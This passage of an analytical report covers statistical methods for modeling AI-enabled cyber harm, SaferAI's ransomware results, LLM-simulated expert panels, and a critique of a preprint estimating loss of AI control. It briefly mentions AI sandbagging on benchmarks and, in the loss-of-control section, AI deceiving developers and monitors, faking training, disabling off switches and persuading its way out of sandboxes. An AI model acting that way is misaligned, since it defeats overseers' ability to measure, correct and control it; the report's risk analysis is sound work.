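2. Calculate z₂ = ρ × z₁ + √(1 − ρ²) × e, which has a correlation of ρ with z₁.
3. Convert z₁ and z₂ to percentiles.
4. Look up the first percentile in the distribution of attempts and the second in the distribution of damage.

Suppose z₁ is 0.88, which is the 81st percentile and gives about 420 attempts. If ρ is 0.5 and e happens to be 0, z₂ is 0.44. That is the 67th percentile, so the damage is $1.9 million instead of its median of $1 million.

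A single correlation doesn't fully describe how two quantities move together. Suppose the Gaussian copula is replaced with one that gives both factors the same percentile in half of all draws and independent percentiles in the other half. The correlation of the logarithms is still 0.5, but the mean expected loss rises from $82 million to $97 million. Attempts and damage are both above their 99th percentiles in 0.5% of draws, about four times as often as with the Gaussian copula. Determining which copula fits better would require enough extreme cases to see how often they coincide, and records of AI-enabled attacks contain far too few.

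Experts would have to supply the correlations instead. An analyst could ask, "If there turned out to be 800 attempts a year, your 95th percentile, what would your median estimate of the damage be?" With a Gaussian copula, an answer of $1 million, the expert's original median, implies no correlation, and about $3.2 million implies a correlation of 0.5. The question is reasonable for one pair of factors, but ten factors make 45 pairs, and the answers have to be consistent with one another. For instance, if A has a correlation of 0.9 with both B and C, the correlation between B and C can't be below 0.62.

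### When nobody knows the dependence

Analysts who know the probabilities of two events but nothing about how they are linked can still calculate limits. These are the Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. For events with probabilities a and b:

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b)

max(a, b) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, a + b)

If two filters each fail 10% of the time, the probability that both fail can be anywhere from 0 to 10%. It is 0 if each filter catches everything the other misses, and 10% if they always fail together, in which case the second filter adds no protection. A regulator who knows only the separate failure rates can't rule out the 10% case.

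Testing the two filters together narrows the range. If testers attack both at once and never succeed in 50 attempts, then under a uniform prior the probability that both fail has a mean of 1.9% and a 95th percentile of 5.7%. This method doesn't require estimating a correlation, but the result applies only to the kinds of attack the testers tried.

How useful the bounds are for an attack depends on how reliable its steps are. If three steps each succeed 95% of the time, the probability that all three succeed is between 85% and 95%, so dependence hardly matters. For ten steps at 80% each, the range is 0 to 80%, and assuming independence gives just one value in that range, 10.7%.

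Murray and colleagues illustrate the OR gate with an attacker who can try both social engineering and software exploits. If, to use invented figures, these work 30% and 20% of the time, the chance that at least one works is between 30% and 50%. The OR-gate formula, which assumes independence, gives 44%. If badly defended companies are vulnerable to both, the two will often work against the same victims, and the true figure will be below 44% and closer to 30%. Positive dependence therefore makes the independent answer too high at an OR gate and too low at an AND gate.

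### The links in the SaferAI models

Murray and colleagues handle dependence mainly by conditioning on benchmark scores and by drawing all factors from one expert at a time. In their cyber paper, they argue that conditioning on the scores helps capture the links between steps, since a more capable AI changes the estimates for many steps at once. Conditioning does this when one capability level is compared with another. But they report results for two fixed levels, the best AI available in late 2025 and an AI that solves every benchmark task. The scores don't change within each set of results, so conditioning on them can't make factors rise and fall together from draw to draw.

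The network does allow a distribution over the scores, to represent uncertainty about the AI or attackers' use of several models. But Cybench and BountyBench each have their own starting node, and starting nodes in a Bayesian network are independent, so many draws would pair a high score on one benchmark with a low score on the other. A parent node for general hacking ability, with arrows to both scores, would fix this.

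Sampling by expert also captures the tendency of one expert's estimates to be high or low together. An expert who thinks AI helps attackers a lot will probably give high estimates for many factors. Suppose one expert's estimates for ten factors are each 1.3 times some middle value, and another expert's are each the middle value divided by 1.3. If the computer picked an expert separately for each factor, the high and low estimates would mostly cancel, and the mean product would be 1.4 times the product of the middle values. If it picked one expert for all ten factors, the mean would be 6.9 times that product. The 6.9 figure is the average of the two experts' own results, while the 1.4 figure comes mostly from combinations of estimates that neither expert holds.

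This method gives a single expert a lot of influence. If eight experts put the mean loss at $10 million and a ninth puts it at $500 million, the overall mean is $64 million, and 86% of it comes from the ninth. A similar effect may partly explain why the mean was above the 75th percentile when the team used its human experts' estimates for the ransomware model.

Sampling by expert also leaves out correlations between one expert's errors. An expert may be unsure how well benchmark performance carries over to real attacks, and a mistake about this would shift all their estimates in the same direction. But once an expert has been picked and the benchmark scores are fixed, the simulation draws each factor independently, so the errors partly cancel. Asking for the probability of each step given that the previous one succeeded doesn't solve this, because the expert could still be too high or too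 low on every step.

Copulas could represent this doubt, but Murray and colleagues left them out for simplicity. Copulas would also have required correlations from experts who already had to give 50 estimates each. A shared parent would probably take less work. Each expert could answer one extra question about how far benchmark performance carries over to real attacks, and then estimate the factors for a good and a bad case. That would still double the number of estimates, unless the analyst assumed that the doubt shifts all the factors by a similar proportion.

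The link between the number of attackers and their chance of success is also mostly missing. Sampling by expert captures a little of it if the experts who expect high success rates also expect more attackers.

None of these choices accounts for an error that all the experts share. A single language model simulated every expert in the eight scenarios without human estimates, so one error could affect all eight scenarios.

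Murray and colleagues discuss one such shared error in their methodology paper. Benchmark scores can be too low because the testers didn't try hard enough to bring out the AI's abilities, or because the AI deliberately underperformed. They call this "a massive common cause of underestimation" across all their risk models, and expect its probability to matter more than any other parameter once a model includes it. Suppose each of nine scenarios has a 20% chance that its scores are too low, with an expected loss of $50 million if they are and $10 million if they are right. The mean total is $162 million whether or not the scenarios share the error. But the chance that the total exceeds $250 million is 20% if all nine scenarios depend on the same scores, compared with 2% if the analyst treats the errors as independent.

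## How many draws are needed and what the work costs

The three hand-worked draws in the earlier example have an average expected loss of $35 million a year. Without draw B, the average would be under $3 million. The true mean is about $46 million, but an analyst working with a real model doesn't know this figure and has to judge how far off the simulated mean is likely to be.

### The error of the mean

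Let σ be the standard deviation of a single draw, so that its variance is σ². The variances of independent draws add up, so the sum of N draws has a variance of Nσ². Dividing the sum by N to get the average divides the variance by N², which leaves σ²/N. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the average and the true mean, is the square root of that:

standard error of the mean = σ / √N

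In the worked example σ is $213 million, about 4.7 times the mean. With 1,000 draws, the standard error is therefore 4.7 / √1,000, or 15% of the mean. Some other results need fewer draws (the errors for the percentiles treat the outcome as roughly lognormal):

| Draws | Error of the mean | Error of the median | Error of the 95th percentile | Error of the chance of more than $50m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
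| 1,000 | 15% | 7% | 12% | 1.2 points |
| 10,000 | 5% | 2% | 4% | 0.4 points |
| 100,000 | 1.5% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0.1 points |
| 220,000 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.1 points |

Halving the error takes four times as many draws. A model with a hundred risk factors needs no more draws than one with five to reach the same error, if their results are equally spread out. This is a big advantage over working through a grid of values, where ten values for each of ten factors make 10 billion combinations.

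The analyst also has to estimate σ from the draws, and a lopsided distribution makes that estimate unreliable. In the worked example, about half of the variance comes from draws above $4.7 billion, which occur less than once in 4,000 draws. Roughly four out of five runs of 1,000 draws contain none of them. Those runs tend to give a mean and an estimated error that are both too low, so they look more precise than they are. For some of the power-law distributions that analysts use for extreme losses, σ is infinite, so the formula doesn't apply and the average converges much more slowly.

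Simulation takes little computing time when each draw only evaluates a formula. A laptop can multiply five numbers millions of times a second. Heavier models have also been manageable for years. *Parallel Simulations for Analysing Portfolios of Catastrophic Event Risk* (2013) describes an insurance model that ran a million trials for a typical contract in just over 20 seconds on a graphics processor. Even a basic graphics-processor version was 3.2 times as fast as the version for ordinary multi-core processors.

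The work takes a lot of computation when the program has to simulate rare events one at a time, run one loop inside another, or analyse a tree with a huge number of combinations of causes.

### Simulating rare events

The SaferAI models calculate the probability of a successful attack by formula, so a very small probability takes no longer to compute than a large one. A program that instead simulates each attack, deciding at random whether each step succeeds, has to wait for successes to occur. If the event has a small probability p, the relative error after N trials is about:

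relative error = 1 / √(N × p)

An event with probability p is expected to occur N × p times in N trials, and an error of 10% requires about 100 occurrences. A one-in-a-million event therefore needs about 100 million trials. Porotsky (2016), in *Rare-Event Estimation for Dynamic Fault Trees*, calls direct simulation of rare failures impossible because it needs at least a billion to 100 billion trials. A billion trials are now feasible if each is very simple, but usually not with a detailed model.

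Analysts simulate events when timing matters. In *Rare event simulation for non-Markovian repairable fault trees*, Budde, Biagi and colleagues (2019) explain that a standard fault tree only needs to record which components have failed. A dynamic tree also needs the order of the failures, and if components can be repaired, the model has to track which ones are failed at the same time. The same difficulty would arise in a ransomware model if defenders could remove the intruder partway through an attack and the intruder could get back in.

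Importance sampling reduces the number of trials by making the rare event more common and then correcting for the change. Budde and colleagues illustrate it with a coin that lands heads one time in 80:

1. Simulate a different coin, which lands heads one time in 8.
2. Count each heads as a tenth of one, because heads is now ten times as likely.
3. Divide the total by the number of flips.

In 1,000 flips the second coin lands heads about 125 times. These count as 12.5 heads, which gives the right answer of 1.25%. The relative error is about 8%, and the original coin would need about 11,000 flips to get it that low.

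The same method helps with lopsided losses. In the worked example, the analyst can draw the damage per success from a lognormal distribution with the same spread but a median of $7.1 million instead of $1 million, then multiply each result by the ratio of the original probability density to the new one at the drawn value. Large losses come up more often but count for less, and about 22,000 draws give the mean to within 1%, instead of 220,000. (For a simple product, replacing the damage with its mean saves just as many draws, but many models have no such shortcut.) A poorly chosen distribution can increase the error, and one that suits the mean may be a poor choice for the median.

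Importance splitting suits attacks because it requires a rare event to be the end of a sequence of less rare ones. Suppose an attack has six steps that each succeed 10% of the time, so that one attack in a million gets through:

1. Simulate the first step 5,400 times. About 540 attempts succeed.
2. Copy each successful attempt ten times, and let each copy try the second step on its own.
3. Repeat this after each of the next four steps.
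4. Count each success at the sixth step as one 100,000th of a success, because there have been five rounds of copying.

Splitting takes about 32,000 simulated steps and leaves an error of about 10%. Direct simulation would need 100 million attacks to reach the same error. If the six steps were independent, the analyst could multiply their probabilities instead. Splitting is useful when later steps depend on what happened earlier, for example on how many traces the intruder has left.

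An expert usually has to decide which partial attacks are promising enough to copy. Budde and colleagues found a way to derive this automatically from the fault tree. They gave several methods the same computing time on systems that they made more and more reliable. Their automatic method produced the narrowest intervals for the most reliable versions in every case.

### Nested loops and slow models

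The two-loop method, which separates lack of knowledge from chance, multiplies the number of model evaluations. With 1,000 outer draws and 10,000 simulated years for each, the computer evaluates the model 10 million times. That takes ten seconds if each evaluation takes a microsecond, but 116 days if each takes a second.

The analyst can often simulate fewer years in the inner loop. With 10,000 simulated years, the estimated chance of exceeding a given loss has a standard error of at most half a percentage point for each outer draw. With 100 years, the standard error is at most five points, and the loop needs a hundredth of the computation. But if the inner loop is too small, its random errors widen the spread of the outer results, which the analyst could mistake for uncertainty about the parameters. A formula for the yearly losses, such as the Poisson distribution in the earlier example,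 can replace the inner loop.

Latin hypercube sampling gets more out of each run by spreading the draws evenly. For 1,000 draws:

1. Cut each input distribution into 1,000 slices of equal probability.
2. Pick one value at random from every slice.
3. Shuffle each factor's 1,000 values separately.
4. Combine the first value of every factor into the first draw, the second values into the second draw, and so on.

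Ordinary sampling might take 40 or 60 values from the top 5% of the damage distribution, while this method always takes 50. It removes the error that comes from each factor on its own, but not the error that comes from how factors combine. In the worked example, the factors on their own account for 35% of the variance, according to the main indices. With many draws, the method therefore cuts the variance of the estimated mean by about 35%, and the error with 10,000 draws falls from 4.7% to 3.8%. The method would remove nearly all the error in a model that adds its factors, such as one that sums costs, but it is less useful for most models of expected loss, which multiply them.

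For a very slow model, even 1,000 runs may be too many. Wilks's rule, named after the statistician Samuel Wilks, gives an upper bound on a percentile from only a few dozen. Each independent run has a 95% chance of falling below the true 95th percentile, so the chance that all n runs do is 0.95ⁿ. The analyst needs this to be at most 5%:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 59

The largest result from 59 runs is above the true 95th percentile with 95% confidence, regardless of the shape of the distribution or the number of inputs in the model. Reaching the same confidence for the 99th percentile takes 299 runs.

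The bound from Wilks's rule can be far too high, though. The true 95th percentile in the worked example is about $180 million. Half of all sets of 59 runs would give a bound above $530 million, and one in ten would give a bound above $1.6 billion. A regulator who used this bound to check a limit of $200 million would nearly always reject a scenario that met the limit. Using the second-largest of 93 results gives the same confidence and a bound that varies less. Wilks's rule is useful for models that take hours to run, but it is unnecessary for a formula that a laptop can evaluate a million times.

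### Trees with many combinations of causes

A tree with 40 yes-or-no events has about a trillion combinations of outcomes. Analysts can reduce these to minimal cut sets. *BDDs Strike Back* (Basgöze, Volk and colleagues, 2022) defines a minimal cut set as a set of basic events that together cause the top event, no smaller subset of which would do so. In the election example, suppose the campaign needs convincing fakes, failed oversight and either targeting or amplification. The two minimal cut sets are then {fakes, oversight, targeting} and {fakes, oversight, amplification}.

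With the earlier invented probabilities, the cut sets have probabilities of 0.03 and 0.04. Adding them gives 0.07, more than the correct 0.058, because the sum counts twice the cases in which both occur. The approximation improves as the probabilities get smaller. Short cut sets also help defenders by showing where few things have to go wrong for harm to occur.

But the number of minimal cut sets can grow very quickly. An attack with ten required steps and three alternative techniques for each has only 30 basic events but 3¹⁰, or 59,049, minimal cut sets. If every event appears only once in the tree, the analyst can calculate the probability gate by gate without finding the cut sets, but this doesn't work when two routes share an event.

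Suppose an attacker has a stolen password with probability 0.3. With the password, the attacker gets in through remote access with probability 0.5 and, independently, through a mail account with probability 0.4. The two routes succeed 15% and 12% of the time, and an OR gate that treats them as independent gives 25.2%. The correct answer is 21%, because both routes depend on the same password.

A binary decision diagram gives the correct answer by considering one event at a time:

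1. If the attacker has no password, the attack fails. Otherwise, go to remote access.
2. If remote access works, the attack succeeds. Otherwise, go to the mail account.
3. If the mail account works, the attack succeeds. Otherwise, it fails.

At each point, for an event with probability p:

P(success) = p × P(success if the event happens) + (1 − p) × P(success if it doesn't)

Working backwards gives a probability of 0.4 at the mail account, 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 at remote access, and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 at the password. The diagram merges identical parts, so a tree with a very large number of combinations may need relatively few of these calculations. *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams* (2023) traces the idea to work by Lee in 1959 and notes that the diagrams can also be used to find the minimal cut sets efficiently.

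The size of the diagram depends on the order of the events. A diagram that started with remote access, then the password, then the mail account would have four points instead of three. Basgöze and colleagues show a tree with five events whose diagram has six or seven points, depending on the order. The difference can be far larger in big trees. Finding the best order is still a research problem.

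Storm-dft's developers tested the program on 215 standard fault trees, the largest with 1,567 basic events. It was competitive with two existing tools when calculating a single probability, and significantly faster when calculating the probability of failure at many points in time. The program builds a diagram of each tree once, then evaluates it for many sets of input probabilities together, by default 1,024 at a time. Monte Carlo draws also change only the input probabilities, not the tree, so the same approach should speed them up.

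For dynamic trees, Basgöze and colleagues separately solve each part in which the order of events matters, replace it with a single event that has the resulting probability, and analyze the rest with a decision diagram. On 124 dynamic trees, this was significantly faster than treating the whole tree as dynamic. An analyst could model a race between an intruder and a security team this way without simulating the entire attack.

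The SaferAI ransomware model has ten risk factors, so it is far too small to need any of this. Decision diagrams would become useful if someone replaced its broad steps with hundreds of specific techniques, but someone would also have to estimate each technique's probability.

### What the estimates cost

SaferAI spent about $10,000 and eight weeks eliciting the human estimates for that one ransomware scenario. Nine experts each gave 50 estimates in each of two rounds, for a total of 900 at about $11 each. That price included written reasons for the estimates, though the experts left 13% of these blank. Murray and colleagues report that a single model can take up to a month of part-time work from people with a rare combination of skills.

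This is small compared with nuclear safety studies. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that NUREG-1150, a US study of five nuclear plants, involved several hundred experts and took years. But at SaferAI's price, human estimates for all nine cyber scenarios would cost about $90,000, and the team would have to collect new ones whenever the benchmarks became obsolete.

Basing each factor on several benchmarks would be better, but it would require many more expert estimates. If each of the ten factors depended on two benchmarks with five levels each, an expert would have to consider 25 combinations per factor, or 250 in total instead of 50. A third benchmark would raise the total to 1,250 estimates. Murray and colleagues suggest combining several benchmarks into one underlying measure of capability. With five levels of that measure, an expert would again make 50 estimates, and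 analysts could use test results to work out how benchmark scores relate to it.

More draws can't make up for having few experts. Suppose SaferAI's nine experts are a random sample of the specialists it could have asked, and the standard deviation of their estimates of the mean loss is as large as the average estimate. The panel's average then has a standard error of 33%. Simulating it with 10,000 draws adds a separate error of about 5%, which brings the total to 34%. Using 220,000 draws would only reduce the total to 33%. Halving the panel's standard error would take 36 experts, and SaferAI had to approach 43 people to get nine.

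Language models remove most of this cost. Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware elicitation with panels of five simulated experts, who gave estimates, received an anonymous summary of the group's answers and then revised their own. A panel cost $10.94 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and $75.59 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and each run took about 11 minutes. At those prices, even 250 estimates per expert would cost about $55 to $380. SaferAI used five simulated experts instead of the 50 in an earlier study partly to save computing time and money, but 50 would now cost at most several hundred dollars per scenario.

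These figures cover only the use of the models. People still have to write the scenario, research the baseline and check the answers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes simulated experts as promising because human experts are scarce and expensive. It also warns that one automated method had been tested on structured tasks such as clinical classification, while the quantities in an AI risk model may be much more ambiguous.

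Low cost also makes it practical to repeat an elicitation when a question turns out to be unclear. The ransomware worksheet listed an average payment of $550,000 and a 30% chance that a victim pays. The human experts estimated the payment, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from the product of the two numbers, $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the problem in the models' reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again. Every simulated expert then started within 6% of $550,000. Repeating the study with human experts could have taken another eight weeks.

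But adding more simulated experts doesn't necessarily improve the estimates. In the first round, different personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points per task, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the panels had seen the group's answers, the difference between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between models shrank only to 4.4. The models' estimates differed most for the number of ransomware groups that would use an AI able to solve the hardest benchmark task. The baseline was 10 groups, and the median estimate was 27 for GPT-5.1, 175 for Opus 4.1 and 30 for the human experts. An analyst with $100 to spend would therefore learn more by running a second model than by adding personas to the first.

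## What published models of AI-enabled harm report

SaferAI's nine cyber models are among the first attempts to carry out the whole calculation and publish the results. Murray and colleagues call these results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. They think the models can already help with relative questions, such as which risks deserve attention first. The paper gives full inputs for one scenario, ransomware against small firms, so readers can follow that calculation from start to finish.

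### Ransomware against small firms

In the table below, the baseline values are the team's best guesses. The values with AI are the peaks of distributions that pool estimates from five experts simulated by a language model. Ranges in brackets run from the 5th to the 95th percentile. "Top-scoring AI" is a hypothetical system that reliably solves every task in the Cybench and BountyBench benchmarks.

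| Input | Baseline | Late-2025 AI | Top-scoring AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Getting into the network | 60% (25–90%) | 66% (18–93%) | 77% (25–92%) |
| Running malicious code | 50% (20–90%) | 61% (10–92%) | 60% (23–90%) |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% (25–90%) | 76% (18–95%) | 82% (26–95%) |
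| Moving between machines | 65% (50–80%) | 70% (45–86%) | 71% (46–89%) |
| Encrypting the data | 80% (60–90%) | 82% (69–93%) | 84% (69–95%) |
| Four other steps, combined | 59% | 61% | 62% |
| Victim pays | 30% (15–50%) | 34% (12–63%) | 30% (12–62%) |
| Ransom, if paid | $550,000 | $627,000 | $625,000 |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

Multiplying the central values gives a rough expected loss for each column:

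| | Baseline | Late-2025 AI | Top-scoring AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts by all groups | 2,000 | 2,579 | 4,423 |
| Success of the whole attack | 6.4% | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Harm per success | $0.82m | $0.91m | $0.95m |
| Expected annual loss | $104m | $258m | $590m |

By this calculation, late-2025 AI multiplies the loss by 2.5 and top-scoring AI by 5.7. On a logarithmic scale, the higher chance of success accounts for 59% of the first increase, additional groups for 20%, greater harm per success for 13% and additional attempts for 8%. A little of the increase doesn't come from AI. The team didn't ask for new estimates for the four combined steps, so their small rise probably comes from fitting curves to the ranges.

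Murray and colleagues instead measure uplift by dividing the mean loss with AI by the baseline mean. That ratio may well be lower than 2.5. Late-2025 AI raises the central value for each of the first three steps of the break-in but also lowers the bottom of each range. For example, the 5th percentile for running malicious code falls from 20% to 10%.

Murray and colleagues calculate a baseline loss of $102 million by multiplying best guesses (they round the harm per success to $0.8 million). Their figure of $103 million with late-2025 AI is the peak of the distribution of losses from 100,000 Monte Carlo draws. Because the methods differ, the similarity of the two figures doesn't show that AI makes no difference. Most draws include a low value for at least one step, and one is enough to make the whole attack unlikely to succeed. The sampled chance of success therefore peaks at only 1.6%, although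 the peaks of the individual steps multiply to 11%.

The baseline inputs are also inconsistent. The team combined three estimates to get 200 attempts per group: about 150 based on staffing, 350 based on the number of successful attacks per criminal, and 400 based on the number of attempts needed to collect one ransom a month. The last two assume that 10% of attempts succeed, but the probabilities of the model's steps multiply to 6.4%. At that rate, they would be about 550 and 625, both above the team's 95th percentile of 500.

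The range for the number of groups is probably too wide. The team set its lower end by taking low values for three uncertain shares at once: the share of affiliates that are groups at this level, the share of those that target such firms, and the share that both steal and encrypt data. If each low value is a 5th percentile and the shares are independent and equally uncertain, the chance of a result that low is about 0.2%, not 5%.

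The average ransom matters less. The team estimated it at $550,000 by multiplying a reported average of $106,000 by about five, assuming that this was a median. If the reported figure was already a mean, the harm per success would fall by only 16%, because recovery costs make up four fifths of the harm.

Murray and colleagues also compared their ransom figures with the $813 million total that the company Chainalysis reported for 2024. Their model implies that roughly 100 criminals collect about $20 million a year in ransoms, which scales up to $600 million for the 3,000 or so people they think carry out such attacks. The two totals are fairly close, which gives some support to the model's estimates of the number and success of attacks but doesn't test its estimates of recovery costs.

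The leading models of 2026 solve nearly all of Cybench. Raising only the inputs tied to Cybench to their top level increases the rough estimate of the loss with AI from $258 million to $277 million. Raising only those tied to BountyBench increases it to $544 million. Almost all of the difference between late-2025 AI and top-scoring AI therefore depends on BountyBench, where the leading models have no well-known score.

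The sampled loss with late-2025 AI has a 90% interval from $9 million to $1.7 billion. If the factors are roughly lognormal, the chance of success accounts for about 45% of this uncertainty, the number of groups for 27%, attempts for 16% and harm for the rest. Murray and colleagues use Borgonovo's delta and conclude that all four factors contribute similarly across their models, but delta makes factors look more equal than shares of variance do, as the worked example showed.

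### Results across the nine scenarios

Late-2025 AI raises the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest relative increase is in invoice fraud by amateurs, where, according to the simulated experts' answers, AI already helped write personalised emails and gather information about victims. Top-scoring AI raises the estimates significantly further. In the simulated experts' answers on sabotage of large facilities, late-2025 AI couldn't help much with sophisticated exploits, but an AI able to solve every benchmark task probably could.

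Human experts estimated only the small-firm ransomware scenario, and their estimates of uplift were much higher than the language model's. Their estimates also had heavier tails for more capable AI, which makes sense because nobody had seen attackers use such systems, but the simulated experts' estimates did not. Human experts might therefore have given larger and more uncertain estimates of uplift in the other eight scenarios too.

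The models show no consistent relationship between an attacker's skill and the uplift from AI. People often expect AI to help amateurs most, because experts already have the skills it provides. The models are weak evidence against this, because the scenarios also differ in their targets and methods. A better test would keep the target and method the same and vary only the attacker's skill.

The increase comes mainly from additional attackers in some scenarios, and from better chances of success or greater damage in others. The number of attempts per attacker is never the largest contributor. The simulated experts' rationale is that more attempts would require more infrastructure and attract more police attention.

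The results for individual steps are also mixed. In their summary, Murray and colleagues report that AI helps most with getting into the network, running malicious code, and the final impact on the victim. Their detailed results add moving between machines and gaining administrator rights. But getting into the network is among the most important contributors in many scenarios and has a negative contribution in others. For a company deciding which step to defend, the results for the kind of attack it faces are therefore a better guide than the average across all nine scenarios.

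The paired ransomware scenarios give little evidence that AI lets attackers take on larger victims. The number of groups attacking small firms rises, but the number attacking large firms hardly changes. For sabotage, more attackers go after large facilities, especially with top-scoring AI, but successful attacks increase less there than at small facilities. The clearest sign of this kind of uplift would be an attacker switching from small targets to large ones, which the models can't show because they estimate each scenario separately.

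Murray and colleagues report that the distributions almost always get wider as AI improves, and they interpret this as growing tail risk. Part of the widening follows automatically from higher losses. If every draw doubled, the standard deviation would double too, even though the analyst would be no less sure in relative terms. In the small-firm ransomware model, the 90% interval for top-scoring AI runs from $30 million to $2.9 billion. That interval is wider in dollars than the one for late-2025 AI, but its upper end is 96 times its lower end, compared with 199 times for late-2025 AI. The simulated experts are therefore more certain, in relative terms, about the top-scoring AI, which didn't yet exist, than about late-2025 AI.

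### Why risk appears to fall in two scenarios

Late-2025 AI seems to reduce the expected loss from state espionage and from ransomware against large firms. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The simulated experts thought current AI could mislead attackers or slow them down, and small reductions in several factors multiply into a larger one. The simulated experts also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline ones, even though the prompt included those.

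The second reason can produce a large fall by itself. Suppose each of three baseline factors has a lognormal distribution with a 90% interval from a fifth of its median to five times its median. A simulated expert leaves the medians unchanged but narrows each interval to between a third of the median and three times the median. Each mean falls by 23%, and the mean of the product falls by 54%. The expected loss would then rise only if AI more than doubled the product of the medians.

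The first reason is plausible for attackers who don't notice that AI is giving them bad advice, as may have happened to some participants in the biology trial. But a skilled attacker who finds a tool unhelpful can stop using it. That should limit any fall in risk from the most capable states, and the simulated experts acknowledged that such attackers could probably avoid much of the trouble. In espionage, all four main factors fall with late-2025 AI, including the number of attackers, though it's hard to see why a state would give up espionage because its AI tools were poor.

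The two falls are therefore probably mostly artefacts. The same effect could be hiding some of the uplift in the other seven scenarios, because their means also depend on how wide a range the language model gave. This weakens the relative comparisons that Murray and colleagues consider most useful, because a scenario can rank lower just because its baseline was more uncertain and the language model narrowed that uncertainty more.

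It would be better to ask how much AI multiplies each factor. The analyst could then draw a baseline value and a multiplier, and use their product for the case with AI. Uncertainty about the baseline would affect both cases equally, and the expected loss would fall with AI only if someone thought that AI made attackers less effective. For success probabilities, the analyst would apply the multiplier to the odds.

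### A probability of losing control of AI

A June 2026 preprint applies the same kind of calculation to a much less familiar harm, people losing control of advanced AI. It estimates a 12.8% chance of this happening by 2070, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%. The preprint was posted without peer review.

The preprint uses a bow-tie diagram, with a fault tree on the left, the top event in the middle and an event tree on the right. Six threats lead to the top event, including an AI that improves itself, one that deceives its developers and one that disables its off switch. Each threat has a starting probability and two or three barriers that might stop it. The probability of each path is the threat's starting probability times the failure probabilities of its barriers.

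For deception, the central values are 0.20 for the threat and, for the three barriers, 0.60 (training the AI to accept correction), 0.50 (monitoring it) and 0.45 (aligning its goals). Multiplying these gives the path a probability of 2.7%. The probabilities of the six paths add up to 12.4%, slightly below the published median because some of the input ranges extend further upwards than downwards.

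Adding the paths assumes that no two of them happen together. If they were independent, an OR gate would give 11.8%. The barriers affect the total much more than this choice does. The six starting probabilities add up to 89%, and the barriers remove about 86% of that risk. One barrier, global limits on computing power, has a failure probability of only 40%, although the preprint's notes describe global enforcement as unlikely.

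Many of these values come from a loose reading of the literature. The failure probability for sandboxing (confining an AI to an isolated computer system) is set at 50% to 70%. The notes state that no source gives this range, and they support it partly with role-playing games in which one person played an AI and tried to persuade another to let it out. For many other barriers, the range is also inferred from a source that doesn't state one. The preprint cites its agreement with expert surveys as support for its result, but some of its inputs came from the same surveys.

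The event tree on the right has six consequences, from collapsing infrastructure to human extinction, each with a severity out of 10 and barriers that might prevent it. The preprint reports an expected severity of 1.85 if people lose control, and concludes that mitigation would work in most cases. But its formula also multiplies by the probability of losing control. Without that factor, the central values add up to 14.1, which exceeds the scale's maximum of 10 because the formula adds consequences that can occur together. Multiplying 14.1 by the mean probability of about 12.9% gives 1.8, close to the published figure. The low score therefore mostly reflects the chance that people never lose control, and is not evidence that they could limit the damage if they did.

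The individual consequences are easier to interpret. If people lose control, there is about a 23% chance that all the barriers against human disempowerment or extinction fail. Multiplying this by the 12.8% chance of losing control gives a 2.9% chance of disempowerment or extinction by 2070.

### Why the interval is so narrow

An interval only three percentage points wide is surprising for an event that has never happened, especially as one of the surveys the preprint cites gives a range from 10% to 80%. The number of draws doesn't explain the narrow interval, because with 1,000 draws the sampling error of the mean is only about 0.04 percentage points.

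Each input has a triangular distribution, defined by a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. Most of the ranges are narrow, and every barrier before the top event has a range of ten percentage points on either side of its most likely value. The chance of losing control would be 4.3% with every input at its lowest value and 30.1% with every input at its highest. The model therefore excludes estimates as low as 1% or as high as 50%.

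The preprint then draws every input independently, so high values for some threats usually cancel out low values for others. The next table shows the size of this effect. Its three middle rows are approximations from the means and variances of the published inputs.

| Calculation | 90% interval |
|---|---|
| As published | 11.3–14.4% |
| Published inputs, all independent | 11.1–14.8% |
| One draw for each barrier used against several threats | 10.7–15.2% |
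| Every range twice as wide | About 10–17.5% |
| Every input at the same percentile in each draw | 6.4–23.5% |

The published interval is slightly narrower than its inputs imply, and the preprint doesn't contain enough detail to explain the difference. The third row accounts for the state-of-knowledge correlation described earlier. For example, global limits on computing power protect against three of the threats, so an error in judging how well those limits work affects the estimates for all three.

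The last row is an extreme case, but some of this dependence is likely. A person who underestimates how capable AI will become by 2070 will probably underestimate several threats and overestimate several barriers. In the preprint's own sensitivity analysis, moving just the six starting probabilities together to their lowest values gives 8.2%, and moving them to their highest gives 17.9%. That range is three times as wide as the interval from sampling every input.

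Dependence between barriers also affects the central estimate, because they can fail for the same reason. An AI that can deceive the people monitoring it may also be able to fake its response to training. If the barriers on each path failed together as often as their probabilities allow, the six paths would add up to 38% instead of 12.4%. The preprint mentions correlated failures as a limitation but still describes the narrow interval as a sign of robustness. The interval can't include the effect of dependence, because every draw is calculated as if the barriers fail independently.

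### Using the results to set thresholds

AI developers publish thresholds at which they promise stronger safeguards. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviews the thresholds for cyberattacks. Most describe a capability. For example, OpenAI's "High" level covers a model that can automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. But Meta bases its thresholds on outcomes, such as large-scale fraud. Google's threshold refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale", which is close to what the SaferAI models calculate, but it doesn't specify how much harm is severe.

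Jackson and colleagues argue that thresholds should be quantitative, so that developers can tell when they are approaching one. They recommend Bayesian networks because analysts can use them to combine different kinds of evidence and can update them as new evidence arrives. Their case study breaks AI-assisted phishing down into measurable variables, such as how AI changes the targeting and volume of messages, and combines these into a risk estimate. They don't propose a single definitive threshold.

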